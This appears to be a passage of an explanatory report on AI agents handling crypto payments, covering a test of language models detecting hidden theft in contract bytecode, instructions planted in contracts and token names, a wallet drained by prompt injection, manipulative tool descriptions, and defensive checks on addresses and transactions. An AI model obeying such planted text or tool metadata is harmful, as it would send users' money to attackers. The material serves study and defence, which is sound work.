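In *The Deception Delta*, Schefold (2026) tested 22 language models for this weakness. Schefold works on digital financial investigations for the state police in Baden-Württemberg, Germany. The test simulates a situation in which an investigator needs a quick assessment of a suspicious contract whose source code isn't public.

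### What a model sees in bytecode

Anyone can read a contract's bytecode from the blockchain, even if the deployer never published the source code. The bytecode is a long string of hexadecimal digits, and each pair stands for one byte. Some bytes are instructions, such as "add two numbers" or "jump to another part of the program", and others are data. The compiler has removed the programmer's comments and variable names, and each function appears only as a four-byte code.

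Text that the program uses, such as an error message, survives as data. For example, the letters "USDC" become 55534443. A model can translate this text directly, but it has to trace the instructions to understand what the contract does. The largest contract in the test was 16.7 kilobytes, or more than 33,000 digits.

Schefold built 13 contracts and never put them on a public blockchain. Two contain an undisguised theft mechanism, which lets a privileged account take everyone's deposits. Nine contain a disguised one, and two are harmless. Each model analysed each contract five times with each of six prompts and rated its risk from 1 to 5. The prompts included a neutral request, a checklist and a warning that contracts may be deceptive. This produced 8,528 answers, excluding refusals and unfinished runs.

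Language models, including some of those being tested, graded the answers by comparing each one with a description of what the contract does. An answer counted as a detection if it described the theft mechanism correctly, even if it then called the mechanism harmless. An answer that reported no theft, or described one that wasn't there, counted as a miss.

### The same theft with and without honest text

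The two undisguised contracts steal in the same way, but one contains honest descriptive text and the other has only generic error messages. The models detected the theft in 49.8% of the analyses with honest text and 32.1% of those without it. A model that relied only on the contract's instructions would have scored about the same on both, so the models relied partly on the text.

This comparison shows that a thief gains an advantage just by leaving out the description. Real thieves have no reason to describe their thefts honestly, so 32.1% is the more realistic baseline. The comparison doesn't show that lies mislead models, because the description was true.

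### Misleading words and disguised structure

The average detection rate was 41.0% for the two undisguised contracts and 21.0% for the nine disguised ones. The disguises fall into three categories: misleading text that makes false claims about the contract, embedded instructions addressed to the model that reads it, and disguised structure that hides the theft in the way the code is organised.

| Deception | Contracts | Answers that described the theft | Answers that described it and didn't excuse it |
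|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 41.0% | About 41% |
| Misleading text | 2 | 37.7% | About 21% |
| Embedded instructions | 2 | 29.3% | About 29% |
| Disguised structure | 5 | 11.1% | About 10% |

The last column, calculated from Schefold's published results, leaves out answers that described the theft but called it harmless.

The models were deceived far more by a contract's structure than by its text. In the two hardest contracts, both disguised by structure alone, the models found the theft 2.3% and 3.5% of the time. Schefold explains that even false text gives a model something to start from, while a purely structural disguise leaves it with only the contract's instructions.

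Misleading text barely reduced the share of answers that described the theft, but it halved the share that also identified it as theft. Its main effect was to make models present the theft as legitimate. However, this category contains only two contracts, and one of them also used disguised structure.

The grading adds some uncertainty. A human expert labelled 50 answers, a sample that deliberately included many the automatic judges had disagreed about, and the main judge matched the expert on 35. Schefold therefore checked the overall result in two ways that didn't need a judge. Models rated the risk at 3 or higher for 89.8% of the undisguised thefts and 83.3% of the disguised ones. They named the theft function's four-byte code in 51.9% of answers about undisguised thefts and 40.5% of answers about disguised ones. Both gaps are smaller than the main 20-point gap, but they are in the same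 direction.

### Describing a theft and then excusing it

Schefold uses the term "rationalization" for answers that describe the theft correctly but accept an innocent explanation for it. The clearest examples come from a contract with about four kilobytes of false documentation, including a fake endorsement from an audit firm. One answer correctly reported that a function sets every deposit to zero and sends the whole balance to another address. It then accepted the documentation's claim that this was an accounting procedure, cited the audit as a sign that the project was legitimate, and rated the risk 2 out of 5. Another answer described the same function and rated the risk 5.

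The models analysed this contract 660 times and described the theft in 326 answers. The main judge classed 84 of these as rationalizations. A second judge, which was better at recognising the pattern, added another 121 that the main judge had marked as misses. The exact number of rationalizations is therefore uncertain, but only the remaining 121 answers, or 18% of all 660, treated the theft as a theft.

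The false documentation also helped some models detect the theft. Schefold tested a version of the contract with the same kind of disguised structure but no documentation, and the models described the theft in only 3.5% of answers. The added text pointed them to the suspicious function. With the documentation, Claude Opus's rate of correct alarms rose by 90 percentage points when it ran without extended reasoning. Most other models gained little because they either still missed the theft or found it and excused it.

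The risk ratings did not distinguish this contract from a harmless one with nearly the same design. Models rated this contract 3 or higher in 69.2% of answers, and the harmless one in 69.3%. Both contracts give their owner a lot of power, which is a reasonable cause for concern but doesn't distinguish theft from ordinary administration. An agent should therefore ask the inspecting model who can move the deposits and where they can go, rather than rely on a single score.

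Models also came up with their own rationalizations when the contract didn't supply any. In one case they assumed that nobody could change a hidden setting, because they saw no function for changing it. In another they took complex, orderly code as a sign of a professional project. Before being told the truth, six leading models rated 50 sample answers for how convincing they were. Rationalizations averaged 3.36 out of 4, compared with 2.96 for answers that missed the theft.

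The checklist prompt almost stopped models from rationalizing the falsely documented contract, but it led them to invent a theft mechanism in 45 of about 110 answers, compared with two to nine answers for each of the other prompts. An agent that rejects a contract whenever the model reports theft would still have avoided this one, but it would probably reject some honest contracts too.

### Instructions hidden in contracts and token names

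Two of the test contracts contain text meant to direct the model's analysis. Both use the same theft mechanism as the undisguised pair. The models found the theft in 30.1% and 28.4% of answers, only slightly below the 32.1% for the version without descriptive text. The hidden instructions seem to have reduced detection little more than leaving out an honest description did.

Telling models to ignore such instructions brought no overall benefit. Schefold tested two of the prompts with and without this warning. With the warning, detection across the nine disguised contracts fell by 0.1 percentage points for one prompt and rose by 1.2 for the other. The warning didn't help with the two contracts that contain instructions either. Its effect on individual models ranged from a gain of 12.7 points to a loss of 13.3.

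One reason may be that obedience to the planted text was not the main problem. The models missed the theft in 656 answers about these two contracts, and in 292 of those they quoted the text or identified it as an instruction. Schefold suggests that the text distracted the models from the code. But they also missed about half of the thefts that came with an honest description, so many of these analyses might have failed even without the distraction.

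Grok 4 sometimes refused to analyse the contracts that contained instructions. A refusal is safe only if the agent stops when it gets no answer.

In this test, the models wrote reports and had no money to spend. An agent with a wallet may read text from strangers every time it looks up a token, and it could act on instructions in that text. Mao and colleagues list token names, contract descriptions and transaction notes as places where an attacker can put instructions. They add that attackers have an unusually direct motive to target financial agents, because they can profit from the resulting trade.

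On May 4, 2026, an attacker used injected instructions to get a wallet linked to Grok to send 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $180,000, according to AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit*. The instructions were not delivered through a token's name.

### How much the bytecode test applies to agents

Each model in Schefold's main test had to give a single answer from the bytecode alone. It couldn't run the contract, look at past transactions, use a program that turns bytecode into more readable code, or ask a follow-up question. A well-designed agent would have at least some of these options.

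Source code made the largest measured difference. Schefold repeated part of the test with eight models, eight contracts and one prompt. Detection rose from 100 of 240 analyses with bytecode (41.7%) to 235 of 240 with source code (97.9%). The models found the theft in the falsely documented contract all 40 times, although five answers understated its severity. They raised one false alarm in 40 analyses of the similar harmless contract.

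This test was small and exploratory, but the gain is too large to dismiss, so the low detection rates in the main test don't apply to contracts with published source code. An agent would first need to confirm that the source matches the deployed contract, which is all that explorer verification is meant to establish. Many deployers also publish no source.

Extra tools help only if they can detect this kind of theft. Schefold ran two standard analysis programs, Slither and Mythril, and neither identified the theft in any contract. The harm came from how individually acceptable pieces of code worked together. TrapHunter, Wu and colleagues' tool for finding traps in token contracts, is better suited to the task because it tests each suspected trap, but nobody has reported running it on these 13 contracts.

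The averages also combine results from very different models, all available in early 2026. Claude Opus with extended reasoning found the theft in 75.6% of the analyses of disguised contracts, while most models found it in less than 15%. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's rate from 30.7% to 51.5% but changed little for the two larger Claude models. A developer who picks a strong model can expect better results than the 21.0% average, and newer models may do even better. On the two hardest contracts, though, no tested model found the theft more than 18% of the time.

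Schefold developed the contracts with help from Claude Opus, tested each one on it, and designed the next to avoid whatever had exposed the last one. A determined thief could do the same, so this is a reasonable way to find weaknesses. But it probably produces harder cases than an agent would usually encounter, and another model might have different weaknesses.

To check for this bias, Schefold had a Grok model generate two more contracts. Twenty models, using one prompt, found the theft in 44% of analyses of one contract and 37% of the other. On the same basis, the rates for the original disguised contracts ranged from 4% to 59%. Both new rates are in the upper half of that range, which fits the suspicion that some of the originals were unusually difficult.

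The small number of contracts also limits the result. For these 13 contracts alone, the 20-point gap between undisguised and disguised thefts is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap is not statistically significant if the analysis treats them as a sample of all such contracts, because only two were undisguised. The test also can't show how often agents would encounter a deceptive contract, because no labelled collection of real ones exists.

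### Conflicting results on false comments

A comment is a note in source code for human readers. It doesn't run as code, so a false comment doesn't change what the program does. Studies differ on how easily false comments mislead language models.

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found that false comments in code had almost no effect on whether models detected security flaws. Eight models reviewed 100 short programs, each with one known flaw, and the full experiment included 9,366 trials. The main set of false comments included claims that a security team had already approved the code. Compared with uncommented code, the change in detection ranged from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of 5, depending on the model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The test could have missed an effect of a few points, and Thornton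 did not adapt the comments to the models.

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a large effect on a different task. They asked 17 models to predict what short programs would output, after adding misleading text or making the code more tangled. Accuracy fell by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. Lam and colleagues attribute the drop to models relying on words as a shortcut, and describe models rationalizing false hints. An earlier version of the paper reports that misleading comments alone reduced accuracy by about 13.5 percentage points.

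Schefold proposes that the two results differ because a model reading source code can compare a comment with the code beside it. With bytecode, the text is often the only part the model can read easily, so the text has more influence. This explanation fits the jump in detection from 41.7% to 97.9%, but it doesn't explain the results in *CodeCrash*, where comments misled the models even though they had readable source code.

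The difference between the tasks may explain more. Thornton suggests that a security reviewer can recognise a familiar flaw regardless of the comments, but predicting an output requires following the program through every step. If so, a model should resist false comments about a common kind of theft better than those about an unfamiliar one.

The attacker's effort also seems to matter. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) showed in *ALIBI* that comments tailored to a particular reviewing system could overturn more than 90% of its correct verdicts, even on readable source code. The four systems they tested used older or smaller models than the best in Thornton's test, so model quality may explain part of the difference in results. Telling the systems to distrust comments helped little, but filtering out claims that the visible code couldn't confirm worked much better.

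Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a larger experiment that tested seven models on 100 malicious web scripts with false safety notices added as comments. The average detection rate fell from 67% to 53% when the notices made up a tiny part of the file, but rose to 99% when they made up a large part, because the models treated so much reassurance as suspicious.

File size affected detection more than the notices did. The models detected close to 100% of cases in small scripts but only 12% to 18% in the largest ones, partly because some were too long for them to read in full. Ethereum limits contracts to a small fraction of the largest scripts' size, so a thief can't hide code in exactly this way. The result is still consistent with Schefold's finding that the arrangement of code can hide more than false words do.

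### Choosing a tool and choosing a token

Choosing among several options is a different task from inspecting one contract. The closest evidence on it comes from research on tools, which agents pick by reading their names and descriptions. Algithami warns that hostile tool descriptions could manipulate agents, and *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports how well this works.

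In one study, researchers added a malicious tool to an agent's tools and wrote a description designed to make the agent choose it. The description contained no commands, so a filter for hidden instructions would have had nothing to find. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o mini, in ten simulated settings such as portfolio management and online shopping. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, the agents used the malicious tool 81% to 95% of the time. They usually completed the user's task as well, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

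When the attacker lacked that knowledge, success rates varied much more between models, from 23% for GPT-4o mini to 83% for Gemma-3 27B. A standing instruction to reject suspicious tools reduced these rates by 6 to 22 percentage points, but reduced the rates for better-informed attackers by at most 7 points. The models Mo and colleagues tested are now old, and none is comparable to current leading models.

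These figures don't estimate how often an agent would buy a counterfeit token. A request for USDC has one correct answer on a given chain, while several tools may suit the same task, so persuasive text can more easily affect the choice of tool. A tool's description can also run to several sentences, while a token search may return little more than a name and a symbol. An agent can also call several tools for one task, so using a bad tool doesn't always mean rejecting a good one.

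*MindGuard* (2025), a study of poisoned tool descriptions, distinguishes between an agent making a call unrelated to the user's request and an agent calling the right tool with the wrong details. Buying a counterfeit token through the genuine Uniswap is an example of the second, because the agent uses the right service but gives it the wrong token address. Mo and colleagues measured whether agents called a malicious tool, not whether they gave a legitimate one the wrong address.

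Their results are more relevant to open-ended requests. If a user asks for "a promising AI token" or "a cheap translation service", the request doesn't identify a specific one, and the agent may compare the sellers' own descriptions. A public registry of agents presents much the same choice as a marketplace of tools.

The attack could also target token lookups. Someone could publish a tool, describe it attractively as a source of accurate contract addresses, and have it return a counterfeit token's address whenever an agent looks up USDC. The agent would be choosing a tool, as in the experiment, and its choice would determine which token it bought.

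## Checking that an address belongs to the intended asset or party

A malicious lookup tool can give an agent a counterfeit token's address, but the agent loses money only if it uses that address without checking it. A useful check relies on information the counterfeiter can't edit, which rules out the token's name, symbol, logo and website, as well as any search service that copies them.

### A six-step check

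An agent can check a token as follows:

1. Fix the chain. The agent finds out which chain the user's money is on and records its chain ID, because the same name, or even the same address, can belong to something else on another chain.
2. Collect the candidates. It gathers every contract on that chain that matches the requested name or symbol, not only the top result.
3. Look up each address in a source that the candidate's deployer can't edit.
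4. Confirm the match in a second source that other people maintain from other data.
5. Compare the whole address, all 40 digits, in ordinary code. The language model shouldn't do this by eye.
6. Continue only if exactly one candidate remains. Otherwise, stop or ask a person, and show the full address and source of each candidate.

The issuer's website can serve as the source in step 3, even though the genuine token's deployer may run it, because a counterfeit's deployer can't change it.

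Suppose the user who asked for ABC has $500 on Ethereum. The three search results fare as follows:

| Question | Genuine token | Impostor | Bridged version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it on Ethereum? | Yes | Yes | No, rejected |
| Is its address on the project's website? | Yes | No, rejected | |
| Is the same address on an independent token list? | Yes | | |
| Do all 40 digits match? | Yes | | |

The impostor came first in the search because its name was a closer match, but that doesn't help it afterward because no later step depends on the name. If the search had returned only the impostor, no candidate would have remained, and the agent should have stopped.

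If the user's money is on the second network, the bridged version is the only candidate, but the agent still has to check it because anyone could have deployed a token called "ABC (bridged)". The best source is a record of the tokens the bridge created. Arbitrum's *Arbified token list* describes software that produces such a record for the Arbitrum network. The software takes an existing list, such as one from the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap, and finds the versions of those tokens that came through Arbitrum's official bridge.

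Two legitimate sources can give different addresses for a token that has moved to a new contract. When Xia and colleagues compiled 2,397 official tokens for their study of scams, they counted the old addresses of migrated tokens as official so that they wouldn't label an abandoned contract as a fraud. An agent that used the same records to buy tokens could buy the abandoned version. If the project's website and a token list give different addresses, the list may be out of date or someone may have hacked the website. The agent can't tell which from the addresses alone, so it should ask the user.

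The same steps work for a person or company the user wants to pay. The trusted source is usually an address the user has saved, and the second source is the payee, contacted separately. If a new address arrives by email, the user could confirm it by calling a phone number they already had. A number in the same email would not be a second source, because anyone who sent a false address could have sent a false number too.

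### What a second source adds

Suppose a search returns 20 tokens with the right symbol, one genuine and 19 impostors. A check always passes the genuine token but also passes 5% of impostors, or 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 impostors per search on average. Across many searches, only 1 / 1.95, or about 51%, of the tokens that pass are genuine.

If two independent checks each pass an impostor 5% of the time, both will pass it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). But the rate stays at 5% if both checks use the same list, because the second repeats the first one's mistakes.

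| | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks that read the same list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given impostor passes | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Impostors that pass per search, on average | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Share of passing tokens that are genuine | 51% | 95% | 51% |
| Searches in which at least one impostor passes | 62% | 5% | 62% |

The last row assumes that the check's mistakes about different impostors are unrelated. In 38% of searches with one check, no impostor passes and only the genuine token is left. An agent that picks at random from whatever passes in each search therefore does better than 51%, getting the genuine token 64% of the time.

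In this example, an agent that stops to ask its user whenever more than one token passes never buys an impostor. With one check, it has to stop in 62% of searches, and its user would soon tire of the questions. A second independent check reduces that share to 5%.

The stopping rule is less safe when the genuine token is missing, perhaps because it hasn't launched yet. The only token to pass may then be an impostor. With 19 impostors and no genuine token, exactly one impostor would pass a single check in 38% of searches, and the agent would buy it. Requiring tokens to pass two independent checks would reduce this to about 5%.

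A small error rate also matters more for a popular token, because more imitations can get through. If a token had 10,000 imitations, a check that wrongly passed 5% of them would let through 500, and two independent checks, each with that error rate, would still let through 25. Error rates like this apply to checks based on judgment, such as asking a model whether a token looks legitimate. An exact comparison with the correct address would let through none, but the source used for the comparison could contain a wrong address. A second source helps only if it doesn't contain the same mistake.

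### Issuers, saved payees and token lists

The address published by a token's issuer is usually the best evidence of which contract is genuine. Circle, which issues USDC, decides which tokens it will redeem for dollars, so the contract it names as USDC is the real one. The agent still has to trust that it has reached Circle's real website and that nobody has tampered with the page. A web address that the user or developer saved in advance is safer than a search result.

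A saved payee is only as reliable as the original check of its address and the security of the place where it is stored. Adding or changing a payee should therefore require the user's confirmation, and the agent shouldn't add one based on a message or the transaction history.

Token lists save each user from researching every issuer. A list is a public file in a standard format that gives each token's chain, address, name and symbol. Uniswap introduced the format in 2020 and explained that projects would put their reputations behind their lists by hosting them on web domains or ENS names they control. Software could then combine lists, for example by showing only tokens that appear on at least three of five reputable ones.

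To propose a token for the list that Uniswap's website uses by default, a person files a request on GitHub. The list's description, reproduced in Socket's *@uniswap/default-token-list*, warns that the maintainers may never review the request, so a legitimate token can be missing simply because nobody reviewed it. Developers download this list as a software package about 29,000 times a week, so a wrong entry could spread to many programs. A program that never updates its copy would keep the error even after Uniswap fixed it.

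According to Trust Wallet's *Token List?*, the company considers a token only if the token's logo and details are already in the company's own asset repository. An agent that checks both the list and the repository is therefore relying on Trust Wallet for both checks.

The arbitration service Kleros runs a registry that no single company controls. Kleros' *Quick Start* describes badges that tokens can receive, including one for contracts that follow the ERC-20 standard and have passed a bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws. That badge is evidence about the code, but a counterfeit can also have sound code. The published list also leaves out tokens whose contracts don't supply a number of decimal places, because the list's format requires one.

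The rule of three lists out of five is weaker if some lists copy from others. Arbitrum's software can build its list from CoinMarketCap's, so if CoinMarketCap lists a counterfeit, the bridged version could appear on Arbitrum's list too. An agent's developer should find out where each list gets its entries before counting it as a separate source.

### What a checksum catches

Ethereum addresses often mix capital and small letters, as in "0x5aAe". The capitals don't change the address, but they let software detect typing errors. Buterin and Van de Sande (2016) defined the method in *ERC-55*. Software writes the address in small letters, hashes it, and capitalises each letter whose corresponding digit in the hash is 8 or higher. Changing one digit of the address produces a completely different hash, so the capitals will probably no longer match.

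Under this rule, a mistyped address has a 0.0247% chance of passing, or about 1 in 4,000. Each digit in a random address has a 6 in 16 chance of being a letter, and a letter has an even chance of having the wrong capitalisation. Each digit therefore passes with a probability of 13/16, and all 40 pass with a probability of (13/16)⁴⁰.

The checksum in an address's capitalization protects an agent that miscopies an address or recalls it imperfectly from training. It works only if the agent's software checks the capitalization it received. Some programs convert every address to lowercase and then recalculate the capitalization, which makes a mistyped address look correct.

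A checksum can't detect an impostor because it is calculated from the address alone. A counterfeit token's address and a look-alike address that a scammer generated both have valid checksums. *ERC-1191* (Rizzo, 2018) proposes including the chain ID in the calculation, so that a wallet could warn a user who pastes a test network address into a payment on Ethereum, but an impostor's address on the same chain would still pass.

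### Names registered with ENS

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) lets users register a name such as "alice.eth" and point it at an address. Only one person can hold a name at a time, which is an advantage over token symbols. But ENS doesn't check that the holder is called Alice, and the holder can point the name at a different address at any time. The agent has to trust whoever told it that alice.eth belongs to the right Alice, and also trust the name's current holder. If the name no longer points to the address the user saved, the agent should ask the user before paying.

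Wallet software can also look up a name's address for the wrong chain. Hu and colleagues found that every wallet they tested that could look up ENS names used the Ethereum record, whatever chain the user was on. This is usually harmless for an ordinary account, because the same private key controls the same address on other chains that use Ethereum's format. But a contract's owner may not have deployed it on the other chain, and in some cases an attacker could deploy a contract there at the same address and receive the money. The researchers found more than 64,000 Ethereum names that somebody had also registered on other networks, and considered them potential targets.

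Scammers have also registered ENS names that look like addresses. When a user entered an address by hand, Coinbase's wallet could treat it as the beginning of an ENS name and suggest the scammer's registration. Hu and colleagues counted 1,136 cases of this scheme, with at least 6,142 victims and losses of more than $1.01 million. An agent can avoid the problem by treating any input that consists of "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal digits as an address and never looking it up as a name.

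### Readable signing

*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), still a draft in November 2026, proposes a standard format for the readable summaries that wallets show before a user signs a transaction. A developer writes a file that describes a contract's functions in plain language, and a wallet uses it to produce a sentence such as "Send 100 USDT to Alice". An agent could also use the file to check its transaction against the user's request.

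Each file applies only to particular addresses on particular chains. The sample file for one token lists a different address on each of three chains, and a wallet must confirm that the transaction goes to one of them before using the description. A wallet therefore can't use the genuine token's file to describe a counterfeit.

The protection is weaker for swaps, because a swap calls Uniswap's router and passes the token's address only as a parameter. Even if the router's file is genuine, the wallet may still take the symbol "ABC" from the impostor's contract. Castillo and colleagues describe a similar attack with a fake USDT. They require wallets to display a warning such as "Unknown token" for any token the wallet can't verify, and they recommend using curated lists and showing full addresses beside names.

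The check then also depends on the wallet's list. If the agent uses the same list, the person's screen will repeat any mistake in it. A token's name can also change how the payment description reads. Castillo and colleagues warn that the name could include the word "to" and somebody's ENS name, making the payment appear to go to that person. Showing the amount, token and recipient in separate fields makes this trick easier to spot.

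The format also depends on who writes the descriptions. Anyone can contribute one to the shared registry, independent reviewers vouch for its accuracy, and each wallet decides which reviewers to trust, according to the Ethereum Foundation's announcement, *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026). A second proposal, ERC-8176, provides the system for these endorsements (Unchained, *Ethereum Foundation Launches Clear Signing Standard to End Blind Signing Exploits*). Castillo and colleagues expect attackers to target any such registry with false entries. They recommend a public history of changes, approval by several parties, and a way to show that whoever submits a description has authority over the contract.

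### Pool size, age and number of holders

A token's market data can expose a crude impostor, but it can't prove that a token is genuine. Each figure has a different weakness:

| Figure | What it adds | How a deployer can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool size | Shows how much money somebody has committed | Deposit real money and withdraw it later |
| Age | Conflicts with a claim to be an established token if the contract is new | Deploy early and wait, or reuse an old contract |
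| Number of holders | Suggests that many people have acquired the token | Send tokens to strangers, or write false balances into the contract |

The number of holders is the least useful sign that a token is genuine. Uniswap points out that a token's creator can transfer it to anyone without their consent. An impostor token may therefore have 10,000 holders, none of whom chose to buy it.

A deployer can't backdate a contract, because the blockchain records when it was created. But a contract's age doesn't show how long it has had its current name. Some contracts let the owner change the name, so a scammer could rename a three-year-old token to match a newly famous one. A counterfeit may also be older than the genuine token if the genuine one has only just launched.

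Pool size is the most expensive figure to fake, since matching the genuine ABC pool would take $20 million. A small pool is weaker evidence of a fake, because many legitimate tokens have one. These figures are therefore better for raising doubts than for resolving them. If the user asked for a well-known token and the matching contract is a day old, the agent should stop, even if a list includes that contract.

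The absence of a scam warning is even weaker evidence that an address is genuine. Hu and colleagues tested 1,000 known phishing addresses on the 39 extensions in their study, and 29 gave no warning for any of them. Three flagged every address. The other seven flagged 8.56% on average and missed every address reported in the previous two months. Many of these extensions may have improved since the test in early 2025, but a blocklist can only contain addresses that somebody has already reported.

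### Keeping the right address once it is found

After the agent has identified the right contract, it has to keep the same address through planning, approval and signing. Algithami's proposed Transaction Intent Schema can help because its formal version requires every token entry to include a chain ID and an address, while the symbol is optional. A request to buy "ABC" without an address is therefore invalid, and the software that handles later steps doesn't have to infer which ABC token to buy.

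The schema doesn't check whether the agent chose the right ABC. An entry for the genuine token and one for the impostor would have the same chain ID and symbol but different addresses, and both would be valid because the schema requires only that an address consist of "0x" and 40 hexadecimal digits. Somebody has to find the address and check that it belongs to the intended token before the schema can remove the ambiguity of the name.

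Algithami pairs the schema with a Policy Decision Record, a signed statement that a set of rules has approved a particular request. The record contains a hash of the whole request. Before signing the transaction, the signing service recalculates the hash and refuses to sign if it has changed. This stops anyone from getting approval for the genuine ABC and then substituting the impostor. If the request contained the impostor's address from the start, the hashes would match and this check would not catch it.

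A readable summary can also disagree with the data. Algithami's worked example describes a deposit of 1,000 USDC, but the amount field contains 100,000,000 of the token's smallest units, which is only 100 USDC because the token has six decimal places. The example also leaves out the chain ID, which the formal schema requires for a token entry. Both look like mistakes in the illustration, but a person who read only the summary would approve the wrong amount. A wallet should therefore write the summary itself from the address and amount in the request, using names from a source it trusts.

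### DX Terminal Pro and its 12 permitted tokens

An operator can avoid most of these checks by choosing the assets in advance. In the trading event DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 agents traded with their users' real ETH for 21 days but could buy only 12 different tokens. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who ran the event, describe it in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*. All the agents used the same Qwen model and traded on Base, a network that uses Ethereum's address format. They took about 300,000 on-chain actions and traded roughly $20 million.

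Users set each agent's strategy and how much risk it could take, but couldn't choose individual trades. The agent could buy, sell or do nothing. Software outside the model checked each proposed trade against limits on size and price and a list of permitted token pairs. The agents' operator could submit swaps on Uniswap, but couldn't withdraw money or call other contracts.

These rules prevented several of the attacks described earlier. If a stranger had launched another token with the same symbol as one of the 12, an agent might have tried to buy it, but the software would have rejected the trade. The agents also couldn't pay a look-alike address or approve a fake airdrop. The operators still had to enter the 12 addresses correctly, since one mistake would have affected every agent.

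The list limited agents to 12 meme tokens launched for the event, so they couldn't buy USDC or any established investment. A list like this suits an agent with a fixed job, such as paying suppliers in USDC, but not one that looks for new tokens. In an earlier simulation with play money, the agents created 5,777 tokens themselves, and a list fixed at the start would have excluded all of them.

A permitted token can still be a bad purchase. The event's rules periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value, although its holders received some compensation. Names can also influence an agent's choice among genuine tokens. Barton and colleagues report a separate test, MEMEbench, that kept the market data the same while rotating 383 token names through 18,560 model calls. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited market data.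 Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen models showed similar patterns.

Barton and colleagues also report that 99.9% of transactions settled successfully, but this figure does not measure resistance to counterfeits. It covers only trades that had already passed the checks, so it would exclude any attempt to buy a token outside the list. Settlement also means only that the blockchain carried out the trade, which can happen even when the token is counterfeit.

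Suppose agents propose 1,000 trades, 100 of them for counterfeit tokens. With a list, the software rejects those 100 and submits the other 900, of which 899 settle. Without a list, it submits all 1,000, and 999 settle, including the 100 counterfeits. The settlement rate is about 99.9% in both cases.

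## Checking what a transaction does before and during execution

An agent can pick the wrong address and still avoid a loss if its wallet refuses the transaction. A second line of defence ignores names and looks at effects: what leaves the wallet, what arrives, and who gains permission to take more later. Each kind of check has a blind spot:

| Check | What it examines | What it can stop | What it misses |
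|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The amount leaving the wallet | A loss above the limit | Any loss below the limit |
| Allowlist | The recipient, contract or function | A payment to an unlisted address | A counterfeit bought through a listed exchange |
| Simulation | The result on a copy of the chain | A pool that keeps the payment | A contract that changes after the test |
| Second model | The request and the proposed calls | A swap with no minimum payout | A fake service that takes the same calls as a real one |
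| Human approval | Whatever the preview shows | A wrong amount | A false name that the preview repeats |
| Post-condition | The result during execution | A payout below the minimum | The right number of counterfeit tokens |

### Limits and allowlists in the wallet

Gong argues that spending caps, asset restrictions, approved counterparties and time windows belong as close to the wallet as possible. Code in the wallet enforces them regardless of the model's output. But it can't easily determine whether a permitted counterparty is appropriate, so Gong leaves that decision to software outside the blockchain or to a person.

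Some commercial wallets for agents already work this way. According to The Paypers, Coinbase's Agentic Wallets cap spending per session and per transaction, and block transactions that Coinbase rates as high-risk. Circle lets the wallet's owner list the contracts an agent may call, the recipients it may pay and the spenders it may approve for USDC, and emails the owner a one-time code to confirm each rule. An agent that can read the owner's email could find that code, so the owner should not give the agent access to that mailbox.

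A looser spending limit can undermine a stricter one. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, an action goes through if any one of the agent's policies permits it. Suppose one policy allows 100 USDC to a particular supplier and another allows 300 USDC to anyone in an emergency. A payment of 250 USDC to a look-alike of the supplier's address would pass under the emergency policy. The protocol does require a person to authorise any change that widens an agent's permissions. It also counts a payment against the limit as soon as the wallet signs it, since the agent could send the signed transaction later.

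### What simulation shows and when it goes out of date

A simulation runs the transaction on a copy of the chain and reports the changes in the wallet's balances. This exposes many contracts with misleading function names, whereas a wallet that can't simulate may show only the function's name, such as "claimRewards". Hu and colleagues tested 39 browser extensions on 17 functions that scammers are known to use, and 15 extensions warned about none of them. They also found 7,049 contracts that used these functions to take more than $15.5 million from victims and gave nothing back. Simulating those transactions would normally have shown the money leaving the wallet.

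A simulation's result can be out of date by the time the transaction runs. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a phishing site that offered free ether. The wallet's simulation showed the user receiving a tiny amount. The scammers then changed the contract's stored data, the user signed about 30 seconds later, and the contract took 143.45 ETH, worth about $461,000. Scam Sniffer recommends that wallets refresh the simulation before important actions and show how old it is. These measures would have helped here, but a scammer can also change the data after the user signs.

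In Hu and colleagues' study, all ten extensions that offered simulation had this weakness, because they tested one transaction at a time and couldn't predict what would run before it in the same block. The researchers call this an inherent limitation.

A contract can also detect a simulation and hide its harmful behavior until the real transaction. MetaMask and another wallet, Rabby, set the transaction's gas price (the fee per unit of computation) to zero in simulations, which doesn't normally happen on the real network. A contract could show the user receiving tokens when the price was zero and take the user's assets otherwise. Hu and colleagues found 26 contracts from 2024 whose transfers or calls to other contracts depended on values like the gas price. Both wallets responded by hiding simulation results for such transactions.

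### Post-conditions

A post-condition avoids the delay because the chain checks it while the transaction runs. The Stacks blockchain has post-conditions built in. In an example from Stacks, a user agrees to donate 5 STX, the chain's coin, but the contract tries to transfer 100. The user's signed transaction permits a transfer of exactly 5 STX, so the chain cancels the transaction. By default, Stacks also cancels a transaction that moves any asset its conditions don't mention.

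These conditions cover only who sends an asset and how much, not who holds it at the end. A user could require a pool to send 240 ABC, but that wouldn't ensure the tokens reached the user's own account.

On Ethereum, the minimum payout in a swap is a similar check on one asset. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general check, which a wallet could attach to a transaction to test everything it changed, including balances, stored data and contract code. If the test failed, Ethereum would undo the changes but still charge the fee. The proposal is still a draft and depends on another proposed change to Ethereum's transactions.

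Even a complete test covers only the transaction it belongs to. A thief can use an earlier approval in a separate transaction, and a bridge's payout happens on another chain. Forshtat and colleagues also warn against taking the expected values from a source that the transaction can change. For example, if the test reads a price from an outside contract, the transaction could move that price first. The wallet should fix its minimum amounts and permitted spenders when it signs.

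### How Proof-Gated Signing works

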